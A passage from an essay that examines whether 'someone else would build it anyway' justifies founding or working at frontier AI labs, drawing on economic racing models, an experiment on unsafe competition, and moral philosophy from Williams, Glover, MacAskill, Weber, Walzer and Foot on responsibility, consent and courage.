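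These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the competition so that three labs would behave as that scenario assumed. All the labs in the model are equally careful, so a newcomer brings no advantage in safety. The model therefore isolates d, the danger added by a faster race. In this scenario the third lab adds 22 percentage points, more than one lab out of three could plausibly offset by being more careful. The effect would be smaller with a lower starting risk or weaker competition.

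Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more goes to speed. Past a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A chief executive in this position can sincerely warn the public while he keeps building, and he can be right about his own firm's interests. But his reason for taking part is that staying out wouldn't save him, which is a much weaker claim than that taking part makes anyone safer.

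The same economists also offer some support for joining. They found that a cautious public project can sometimes help, and that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A safety-minded lab might hope to be that company.

Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up when one lab holds back, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each firm keeps anyway. In the main scenario, a small act of restraint doesn't affect them and a large one slows them only partly, so a single careful lab achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In either model, the newcomer helps by being slower than the others and convincing them that it will stay slower, which is hard to do while releasing some of the strongest AI systems in the world.

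### When belief in a race starts one

In the simple model, a founder can estimate but not influence q, the chance that others build the system anyway. But the others are making the same decision, partly by guessing what everyone else will do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from full speed down to a complete pause. Safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no danger while the stronger firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

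When the danger is slight, the firms race. When it is severe, they hold back out of self-interest. In between, either pattern can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. The technology and the danger can be the same in both cases, with only the expectations differing. In this middle range, a founder who says that someone will build it anyway may be right, but only because enough people in the same position believe it.

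Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a long lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that more information increases the danger, but in their model each team chooses its precautions only once, so it can use information only to judge how big a gamble it needs. Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other over time, so a firm that can watch its rival can hold back only as long as its rival does. Their model is closer to the situation of companies that release several models a year.

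Some experimental evidence suggests that people do respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between "safe" and "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. This chance was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

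Among the 338 people analysed, an opponent's unsafe choice in one round did predict a player's unsafe choice in the next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically weaker. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that people cut corners because they see others doing so, even when the danger has not changed.

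The history of the leading labs looks like the same process on a larger scale. Altman proposed what became OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AI first. Several of OpenAI's senior researchers left and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk then founded xAI, and Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence, though both men thought AI could wipe out humanity. Each founder could cite the existing labs as proof that the race was on, and starting another lab added to that proof.

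Musk has since come to think that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He competes with both companies and has sued OpenAI, so he has reasons to say this, but he is also blaming himself. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, blames the companies collectively in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He says it is "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

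The order of events doesn't prove that fear of rivals drew in founders and investors. AI was also becoming more powerful and more profitable throughout these years, which would have attracted them anyway. Both causes probably contributed. Several large companies are now committed to building frontier AI, so one newcomer's beliefs have much less effect than Altman's did in 2015.

The question is more open between countries. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from mid-2025, argues that no state has to race, and that a state that refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. It cites research that found no public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI at the time. If China was not racing, a country that raced to beat it risked creating the opponent it feared. People can also be wrong about a rival's progress, as many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb were about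 Germany's.

Amodei calls the inevitability of doom a self-fulfilling idea, but he does not apply the same reasoning to the inevitability of powerful AI. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei ends up affirming his commitment to racing and "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". Amodei may be right about the others, but he leads one of the companies whose conduct makes the prediction true, and repeating it gives his rivals a reason to keep going.

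### The race to the top

So far the effect on rivals has been mostly harmful. Anthropic's best answer is that s, the risk it removes by influencing them, is large. Amodei makes the claim in the form this check requires, writing that the company could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That claim covers the whole industry, not only Anthropic's own models.

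Amodei describes several ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice. When one accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

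This is believable, since labs compete for a small number of researchers and a manager who keeps losing them will want to know why. But it is the recollection of the person with the most reason to believe it, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may mention the practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He adds that the results are usually good anyway. If a company adopts a useful safeguard because of a misunderstanding, the safeguard still works, though the company may drop it after discovering the mistake.

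A recent episode may be an example of the influence Amodei has in mind. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Later that month Anthropic and five other AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the accord, though the government and the other companies may have had their own reasons. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It may therefore make rivals more careful without slowing the race.

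Safety practices have often spread slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic cites its own as proof that a race to the top can work, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one. That is almost as long as the dangerous period in Gan's three-lab scenario. The essay also points out that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. This matters a great deal if any one of several developers could cause a catastrophe, because the company that cares least about its reputation for safety is both the most dangerous and the hardest to influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

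Competitors may also use better safety methods to go faster. In one of his variations, Gan made safety research 25% more productive for everyone. If the labs had kept the same speed, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63%, but they raced harder and it fell only to 66%. On those figures, the race to the top still reduces the risk, but by about a quarter less than it would have.

Amodei concedes that having this influence means a faster race. If he is right that the influence weakens but does not vanish when a company gives up the lead, dropping back a little would reduce both s and d. Which would shrink more is an empirical question, and he does not estimate either.

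Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He thinks that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company is racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. Its example encourages rivals to do the same. If even the best practices cannot keep a superintelligence under control, spreading them does little to offset the real harm of everyone building one sooner.

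How much force this has depends on what "inadequate" means. A seat belt is inadequate protection in many crashes and still saves lives, and safety practices that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would be well worth copying. But if a single missed flaw can be enough to lose control of a superintelligence, practices that fall short may be worth almost nothing, and s would be close to zero. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, shares Mowshowitz's view that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The case for a race to the top looks strongest for the dangers of present systems, such as misuse by criminals, where ordinary safeguards already prevent much of the harm.

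### Did safety-minded researchers speed AI up?

Critics say that Anthropic's founders sped up AI before they started the company. In 2017 Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder, helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, which was later used to turn raw language models into usable chatbots. In 2020 both men helped write "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" with Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who also went on to co-found Anthropic. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The same year Amodei's team at OpenAI built GPT-3, a far larger model than its predecessor. These results showed other labs that spending more on training would produce better models.

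The critics say no other company was then ready to train language models on that scale. Google had invented the underlying design, but its executives held off on a large investment until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The critics think a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without the safety-minded researchers. Google's hesitation is fair evidence that there would have been some delay, but the critics are guessing how long it would have lasted.

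One reply is that somebody would have scaled up language models soon enough. This is plausible, but the dispute is about when that would have happened, not whether it would. Another reply is that building early avoids what AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If nobody trains large models while computer chips get cheaper, someone may later use the accumulated computing power to make a sudden leap. On this view, building early makes progress more gradual, and so safer. But building early also increases the supply of chips. ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into computing, and Altman sought money to build more chip factories.

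The best reply is that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, the people left at the frontier will be those who fear it least. Defenders of Anthropic regard this as the main effect of staying away, and the delay as a small one. They ask how many months of delay would justify leaving the technology to people who don't take the danger seriously.

The value of a month's delay depends on how people use it. In Gan's scenario, when three labs are racing at full speed, one extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, because safety researchers use the time to learn things that protect against every later system. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous systems. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many safety problems can be studied only in powerful models. If that is right, safety research could gain little from the years before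 such models existed, and little was lost by building them early. The critics can answer that laws, institutions and public understanding also need time, and can improve before a powerful model exists. Here the critics seem to have the better case, since in November 2026, when Amodei was already calling for a slowdown, he could offer only an "early outline" of the legislation he wants for frontier AI.

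The result of this check can also differ between the founders' decision in 2021 and the company's position today. Even if starting Anthropic made the race more dangerous, closing it now would not undo that. Its published methods would still be public, and rivals would compete for its customers and probably hire many of its researchers.

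## Second check: does "someone else would do it" lift the responsibility?

Suppose a lab passes the first check because others would build the dangerous system anyway and the lab's presence lowers the overall risk a little. The lab may still have something to answer for. If a thief takes a purse that another thief was about to take, the owner is no worse off than she would have been, but the thief still has to give the purse back. A person's responsibility doesn't always match the difference she makes, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about how much the two can diverge.

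### George's job offer

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

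A safety-minded lab makes nearly the same argument, with a careless rival in place of the keener young chemist. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, the older man is right that George should accept. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and he also objects to how easily utilitarianism leads to it.

Williams is arguing against what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that I am responsible for a bad outcome whenever I knew I could have prevented it and chose not to. He tests it on a second case. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty innocent villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, so he accepts that we may sometimes do something terrible to prevent something worse. But he insists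 that if Jim refuses and the soldiers fire, the killing is theirs, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative."

Williams uses "integrity" to mean the connection between people's actions and the commitments on which they have built their lives. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment. If he must drop it whenever a worse person's plans change which choice has the best outcome, then his actions depend on other people's projects, and his own convictions count as one preference among many.

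A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that George is putting his own clear conscience ahead of other people's welfare. Williams calls this charge of squeamishness powerful, but says it adds no new fact. The critic is only asking George to treat his revulsion as an unpleasant feeling, when George takes it to express a judgment that the work is wrong. Williams's answer is fair, though George's judgment may still be mistaken. Williams also concedes that the villagers are right to have no interest in Jim's integrity. The people AI might kill are in the same position, and have little reason to care whether a founder's conscience is clear.

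George differs from an AI founder in important ways. He hates the weapons he would help make, so the work would betray his convictions. Building AI doesn't betray Amodei's convictions in the same way, because he wants its benefits. Carlsmith is closer to George, because he works for a company developing superintelligence but believes that its benefits don't currently justify the risk. George would also be filling an existing job, while a founder creates a new laboratory.

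George is also obscure, so Williams sets aside the "precedent effect" in his case, meaning our tendency to think we may do whatever someone else has actually done. He says the effect depends on how public the act is and on the status of the person who does it. The founders of a frontier lab are famous and explain their reasons in long essays, so other people are quite likely to follow their example.

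### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover took the consequentialist side two years later. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) begins with a scientist who defends weapons research with the same argument as George's older colleague. If the defence works, it is hard to find any act it wouldn't excuse, since someone will always apply for a job as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will struggle to refute it.

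Glover first separates the claim that my act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if that fraction is too small to notice. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

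The principle applies to much of the work at AI companies. An engineer who brings a dangerous system forward by an hour makes an undetectable difference, but several thousand of them can bring it forward by months. Each engineer is responsible for a share of those months.

The claim that one's choice makes no difference at all is harder to answer, and Glover's main advice is to look for side effects. The scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do something useful that the rival candidate might never have done. He also makes the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. He also slightly improves the moral climate of his profession, since acts of moral independence, Glover writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Glover admits that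 these effects may be negligible for an unknown scientist with a family to feed, though they could be very large for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell.

Some side effects reinforce themselves. When a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and a small party that gains votes looks more electable and gains more. Glover calls these spirals and says we often underrate them, partly because nobody can predict where one will start. The first check described a possible spiral in AI, in which each new lab becomes evidence to the next founder that a race is under way. A company that has counted only its direct effects on safety hasn't shown that its presence makes no difference or improves things.

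Glover accepts the argument where the side effects are too weak to defeat it. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover suspects that people find this principle attractive because they confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot the villager and still think that he chose wrongly. The distinction matters when judging courage, since an engineer who resigns from a lab may show great courage even if the world would have been safer had she stayed, and a founder whose company happens to reduce the danger may have shown none.

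Glover concludes his paper by saying that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that people would use specious versions of it to rationalize all sorts of terrible behaviour. AI developers have instead made the argument publicly. Anthropic, for example, makes it in a published document that it trains its models on, where any future competitor can read it. Publishing the argument is more honest than hiding it, and it lets outsiders criticise the reasoning. But anyone who spreads an argument this easy to abuse has some responsibility to say when it fails.

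### How replaceable is a lab?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the agent did not. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) uses the idea to defend taking a well-paid but morally controversial job in order to give the money away. In one of its examples, a charity doctor saves ten lives a week. The next-best applicant would have saved nine in her place, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

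The same comparison with what would have happened otherwise applies to harm. MacAskill considers an altruistic engineer who goes to work for an oil company. Someone else would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution, so the engineer makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. He argues that the victims of climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He compares her to Jim, whose one victim was going to die anyway.

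MacAskill treats cases differently when taking the job changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat may do no more total damage than her replacement would have, but she hurts different people. He thinks this can still be acceptable if she doesn't intend the harm and either reduces it or produces a much greater benefit. A slightly greater benefit isn't enough, because causing harm counts against an act more than providing an equal benefit counts for it. For example, he thinks it would be wrong to bomb a target to save 101 people, knowing that the bombing would kill 100 civilians.

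AI raises both kinds of case. The developers' argument is strongest when the danger is human extinction, because the possible victims are the same whichever company causes it, and a lab that really lowers the total risk lowers it for everyone. But if criminals use one company's model to attack a hospital, the patients who die may be people no rival's model would have harmed. For dangers like that, a lab that relies on MacAskill's reasoning needs to do much more good than harm, so narrowly passing the first check would not be enough.

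MacAskill's best historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, making mess kits and later ammunition, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill stresses that Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have. Few people think Schindler should have left to avoid taking part. A safety-minded lab at the frontier can claim only part of this defence, because it does not reduce harm by deliberately making its models worse than its rivals'. It tries to make them better, on the grounds that it needs customers and influence, and hopes to offset the danger in other ways.

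MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, because the weapons job would violate his deepest commitments, but argues that many people have no such commitment against the career in question. He also does not extend his argument to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing or child trafficking, however replaceable the worker. He notes that reprehensible careers, unlike controversial ones, are typically illegal. But running a 10% risk of human extinction is legal in most places, mainly because nobody had a reason to forbid it, so this distinction is little help with a new technology that lawmakers have hardly begun to regulate.

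Replaceability also reduces the good that a developer can claim. If a rival would have released an equally useful medical model six months later, the lab deserves credit for only those six months of benefit. A company that discounts its harms because others would have caused them anyway has to discount its benefits in the same way.

People are often less replaceable than they think. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms don't have a fixed number of posts and hire every good candidate they can find. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he does not consider unethical. Taking a job at such a firm doesn't deprive anyone else of one, so a person who refuses to work there leaves the firm with one fewer employee.

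Other firms hire fewer people as wages rise, and there the answer lies somewhere in between. In the simplest economic model, one more willing worker increases total employment by

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d measures how strongly employers' demand for workers responds to pay, and e_s how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, each recruit adds half a worker to the industry. If a firm takes everyone who is good enough, e_d is in effect infinite and each recruit adds a whole one. Replying to Kuhn, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8. He agreed that people misuse replaceability when they treat their own contribution to a harmful industry as nothing. Another commenter argued that even a firm that seems to hire everyone qualified will raise its standards as more people apply, which brings the figure back below one.

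Leading AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so the figure for a top researcher is probably high. This is awkward for recruits who are told both that their talent is rare and that someone else would do the work just as well. Both can be true if their talent for safety research is rare and their contribution to more powerful models is ordinary, but each recruit has to check whether that applies to them.

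A similar question arises for a whole company. A new lab might take investors, chips and customers that would have gone to a less careful one, or it might attract new money to the industry. If investors are willing to fund every credible team, as they have often seemed to be, the new lab mostly adds to the industry rather than displacing a less careful lab.

### When every lab uses the argument

Critics of a lab may ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this question adds nothing. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of an act must include what other people will do, and that the question then has the same answer as "what happens if I do it?". Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and be destroyed because no other country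 had.

A better version of the objection doesn't assume that others will behave well. Several labs use the "better us than them" argument, and if everyone who finds it convincing acts on it, together they create much of the race that each cites as its reason for joining.

This can happen even when every lab has its facts right. Imagine one reckless company that will build a dangerous system whatever anyone else does, and three careful labs that are deciding whether to compete with it. The figures are invented:

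| Careful labs that join | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 14% |

The first careful lab to join turns a leisurely project into a race, which raises the risk by six percentage points. Each of the two later labs spreads better safety practices, which lowers the risk by one point. Each of the three can then truthfully say that the risk would rise from 14% to 15% if it left, so they all pass the first check. But together they have raised the risk from 10% to 14%, and it would fall again if they all left at once, assuming the race would die down without them.

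The labs may also disagree about which of them is the most careful. A founder needs only to be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead, so several founders could be right, but they can't each be safer than all the others. A founder who knows how many people have sincerely made the same claim should be less sure of her own.

Carlsmith discusses a version of this objection in a footnote, which likens the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. On some theories of rational choice, a person in this position should follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons as she does to follow. Anthropic would then have to stop, since it would want all the labs to stop.

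He answers that some companies in the race, and some that might enter it, profess beliefs and intentions suggesting they would "charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does". They do not reason as Anthropic does, so we cannot infer their choice from Anthropic's, and they would ignore its example if it stopped.

This is a good answer to the demand that one company shut down by itself, which is all that Carlsmith uses it for. Its strength depends on how capable the determined rivals are and what they would really do. Restraint by the careful labs gains little time if the rivals are level with them, but it could gain a good deal if the rivals are two years behind and partly depend on copying the leaders. A company may also announce that it will never slow down to discourage competitors or please investors, and one that would ignore a rival's example might still obey a law. Carlsmith himself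 supports coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

His answer doesn't work among labs that all rely on the argument. Each says it builds because the others do, so its choice depends on theirs. In the invented example, the three careful labs could cut the risk by almost a third if they left together, even though the reckless company never changes course. The existence of one determined rival therefore doesn't settle what the others owe the rest of us. At the least, a lab that gives its competitors' conduct as its reason for building should say what it would do if they stopped, and try to find out whether they would. The sixth check covers whether the labs have done this when it was expensive.

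### Guilt for the sake of something worse

The best case for calling the developer's choice courageous comes from political thought, where writers have long held that a good person may have to do wrong to prevent something worse.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, during a revolution, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted two ways of acting morally. A person who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right in itself and leaves the results to God or to other people. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of her actions and plans for people's ordinary failings. Weber thought that anyone who enters politics takes up dangerous means, because politics works through power and ultimately force, and that people who want to save their souls should look elsewhere.

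In Weber's terms, a researcher who refuses to work on frontier AI because it is wrong to gamble with human lives acts from conviction. If her refusal leaves the technology to people who don't care about the danger, she has kept her principles and others will bear the consequences. A founder who takes part can say that she faced the fact that nobody was going to stop, and gave up the comfort of being blameless. She will be in the wrong if it goes badly, and many of the people she respects will despise her even if it goes well. Accepting that takes courage if she has judged the situation correctly, and it fits the Socratic idea, which Williams mentions in a footnote, that courage involves keeping a clear sense of what matters most.

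Weber's ethic of responsibility doesn't excuse the founder, however. He says that people who act purely from conviction blame the world, or other people's stupidity, when things turn out badly. Those who follow the ethic of responsibility don't shift the blame for results they could foresee. A founder can therefore appeal to Weber before she acts, when she explains that rivals will build AI anyway, but not afterwards to blame those rivals for what her own system did.

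The American political philosopher Michael Walzer developed the idea in *Political Action* (1973), an essay on the problem of dirty hands, in which someone does what seems necessary and still does wrong in doing it. Walzer imagines a politician who has campaigned against torture and takes office during a rebellion. The police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. The politician orders the torture but continues to believe that torture is wrong.

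Walzer argues that the politician may have been right to give the order but has still wronged the man in the cell. A utilitarian would disagree, saying that if the order was justified, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer argues that we can recognise a moral politician by his dirty hands. He would have refused to give the order if he cared only about morality, and he would pretend his hands were clean if he cared only about politics.

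Walzer then asks what should happen to such a person. He finds Weber's answer too private, because Weber's hero suffers only in his own conscience and nobody else can tell how much. He prefers the example of the Russian revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill an official and accept that they must die for it. Walzer doesn't want politicians executed, but he thinks they should acknowledge the wrong and accept a penalty that other people can see. He regrets that there is usually nobody to impose one.

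A lab that wanted to meet Walzer's condition would have to begin by admitting a wrong, not just a risk. Anthropic has moved toward this by accepting full responsibility in Claude's constitution. But the constitution also describes the decision to build as a calculated bet, and someone who loses a reasonable bet has been unlucky but has done nothing wrong. Carlsmith, writing for himself, says more bluntly that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should "face this fact directly".

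The other half of the condition is harder for a company to meet. Walzer's politician gains nothing from the torture, and Camus's assassins lose their lives, but the founders of a successful AI lab become extremely rich. Hostile press coverage is a small penalty next to a fortune. Giving most of the money away is a larger one, but the founder still decides how much to give and to whom. To meet the condition properly, founders would have to accept a penalty they don't control. For example, they could support laws that make them personally liable for the damage their systems do, or give an outside body the power to remove them.

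No penalty of this kind would be proportionate to a catastrophe that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to impose it. Founders would have to give something up earlier, while the danger is still only a risk. That is a reason to look at what they are giving up now and to give little weight to their promises to answer for the harm later.

The comparison with politics is also too favorable to the developers in one respect. Unlike the founders of AI companies, Walzer's politician was elected by citizens who knew he might have to make such decisions for them. This difference is discussed under the third check.

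### As a reason and as an excuse

"Someone else would do it" can be a good reason. George's older colleague, Jim and Schindler all appeal to something true about what other people will do, and a person who ignored such facts would be choosing blindly. Used this way, the claim helps someone choose between particular courses of action before she acts, and it could turn out to be false. It also limits what she may do. If a founder builds AI because a rival would build it less carefully, her reason supports only building it carefully. It doesn't justify releasing a model as hastily as the rival would have, or carrying on once the rival has stopped.

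As an excuse, the same sentence has no such limits. It covers whatever the company does, including things that make it no safer than its competitors, and people usually say it after the decision, when asked who is to blame. Psychologists' experiments on people who use this excuse bear on the fourth check, but an outsider can often tell the excuse from the reason without knowing anyone's motives. She can ask the lab which rival it has in mind, what that rival would have done, and what the lab does differently as a result. A lab that can answer these questions about its decision to enter the field, but not about its latest release, had a reason to enter but is making an excuse for the release.

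A developer with a good reason to build something is still responsible for what it builds, just as Jim, who has a reason to shoot, would still be the one who killed the man if he did.

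## Third check: whose lives are at risk, and who agreed?

Aristotle's brave man risks his own life in battle, so if he misjudges the enemy, much of the harm falls on him. A founder who misjudges AI could kill people who have never heard of her company. Coxon's charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives" is partly a complaint about the odds, but it would still have some force if the odds were good, because those lives are not the labs' to risk.

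Risking other people's lives is sometimes acceptable. We let strangers drive past our children because they have passed a test, carry insurance and answer to the courts, because each adds only a tiny risk, and because nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Without those conditions, driving would look much more like a wrong done to pedestrians. So we need to know which conditions make it acceptable to endanger others, and whether a frontier lab meets them.

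### The soldier, the commander and the surgeon

A volunteer soldier who storms an enemy position mainly risks his own life, and he agreed to do so when he enlisted, whereas an AI developer mainly risks the lives of other people, who haven't agreed to it.

A commander is a closer comparison. In June 1944 Dwight Eisenhower, who led the Allied forces in western Europe, ordered the invasion of Normandy from England, although his air commander had warned him that the airborne troops might lose half their men or more. Eisenhower was in little physical danger. Before the landings he wrote a note, in case they failed, saying that any blame was his alone. Most people would call his decision brave. He faced possible disgrace and the possibility of having sent thousands of men to their deaths, and he did not understate the danger to them.

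Someone can therefore show courage while risking other people's lives, but the courage lies in how he bears his own part of the burden and does not entitle him to risk theirs. Eisenhower was entitled to send soldiers into battle because the Allied governments had appointed him to fight a declared war and could dismiss him. Many of his soldiers were conscripts, so his right to command them did not rest on their individual consent.

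A surgeon also risks someone else's life without sharing the danger. She is allowed to operate because the patient has agreed, after hearing what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. If he arrives unconscious and will die without surgery, she can operate on the assumption that he would want it. She can't rely on that assumption once he wakes up, and if he then refuses a further operation, she must not perform it, even if she is right that it would save him.

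| | Commander | Surgeon | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to impose the risk | Appointment by a government | Medical licence and the patient's permission | The ordinary right to run a business |
| Consent of those at risk | From volunteers, not from conscripts or civilians | Yes, except in emergencies | From some investors and staff, but not the public |
| Accountability | Dismissal or court martial | Courts and medical boards | Courts and regulators for lesser harms, nobody after extinction |
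| Shared danger | Sometimes | No | Yes, in the worst outcomes |

Authority is a weak point for the labs, because their legal permission to sell a product is very different from an appointment to take chances with everyone's survival. That is true even though laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

Consent is weaker still. Anthropic's investors come closest to giving it, since the company's share filing warns them of existential risks and they can decline to buy. Everyone else bears the same risk without being able to decline. Informed consent would also require telling people honestly what the plan is. Carlsmith spent a good part of a year writing up the most promising plan he could see for building superintelligence safely. In his summary, the plan is "to either get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the ...".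 Few people would agree to a plan like that unless they thought refusing was even more dangerous.

### If the founders would die too

The people running the labs share the danger more fully than Eisenhower did. If AI kills everyone, it will kill the founders and their children too, so defenders of the labs reasonably ask why anyone would build it without believing that was the safest course.

Founders share the risk of extinction, which is evidence that they are sincere. A factory owner who lives upwind of his own chimney may not care who breathes the smoke, but a founder who thought her company made extinction more likely would know she was endangering her own family. If she carries on, that suggests she doesn't think so, or thinks the benefits are worth the danger. The evidence is not conclusive, because people do accept some extra risk of death for money or a place in history.

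However, sharing the danger doesn't give her permission to endanger others, because she can accept a risk only for herself. A bus driver who takes a mountain road at twice the speed limit is in as much danger as his passengers, but they still have a right to object. The surgeon may operate, even though she shares none of the danger, because her patient has agreed.

The appeal to shared danger also fits badly with the rest of the developers' case. If others will build dangerous AI anyway, a founder is exposed to it whether or not she takes part. If she is right that joining lowers the overall risk, then joining makes her own life slightly safer, whereas a soldier adds to his own danger by enlisting. She may be in real danger, but she has not given up her safety for anyone else's sake.

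Founders and the public also stand to gain very different amounts. If all goes well, the founders will be among the richest people in the world, while most people will get some share of better medicine and cheaper goods, and some will lose their jobs. In disasters short of extinction, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, the founders are unlikely to be victims.

### Boldness in a bad cause

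Even if a lab has no right to impose this risk, its founders might still be brave. In her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978), the English philosopher Philippa Foot considered a more extreme case, a "sordid murder" done for gain or to get rid of an inconvenient person, which the murderer could carry out only by facing real danger. In a remark quoted in the blog post *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, she says that such a man is certainly no coward. He lacks a fault that another villain might have had. But lacking a fault is not the same as showing a virtue, and Foot doubted that we should be happy to call the murder an act of courage.

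Foot compares courage with a poison. In the passage quoted in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), she points out that arsenic is a poison even when it does not act as one. Courage is likewise a power to produce good action, though it "is not operating as a virtue" when a murderer uses it for a bad end. For Foot, this explains why it sounds strange to call the murder courageous, though she does not rule the description out. She also considered saying that the murderer has courage but that it is not a virtue in him. One crime seemed to her too little evidence for that, since the same courage might help him do innocent or good things for his family and friends.

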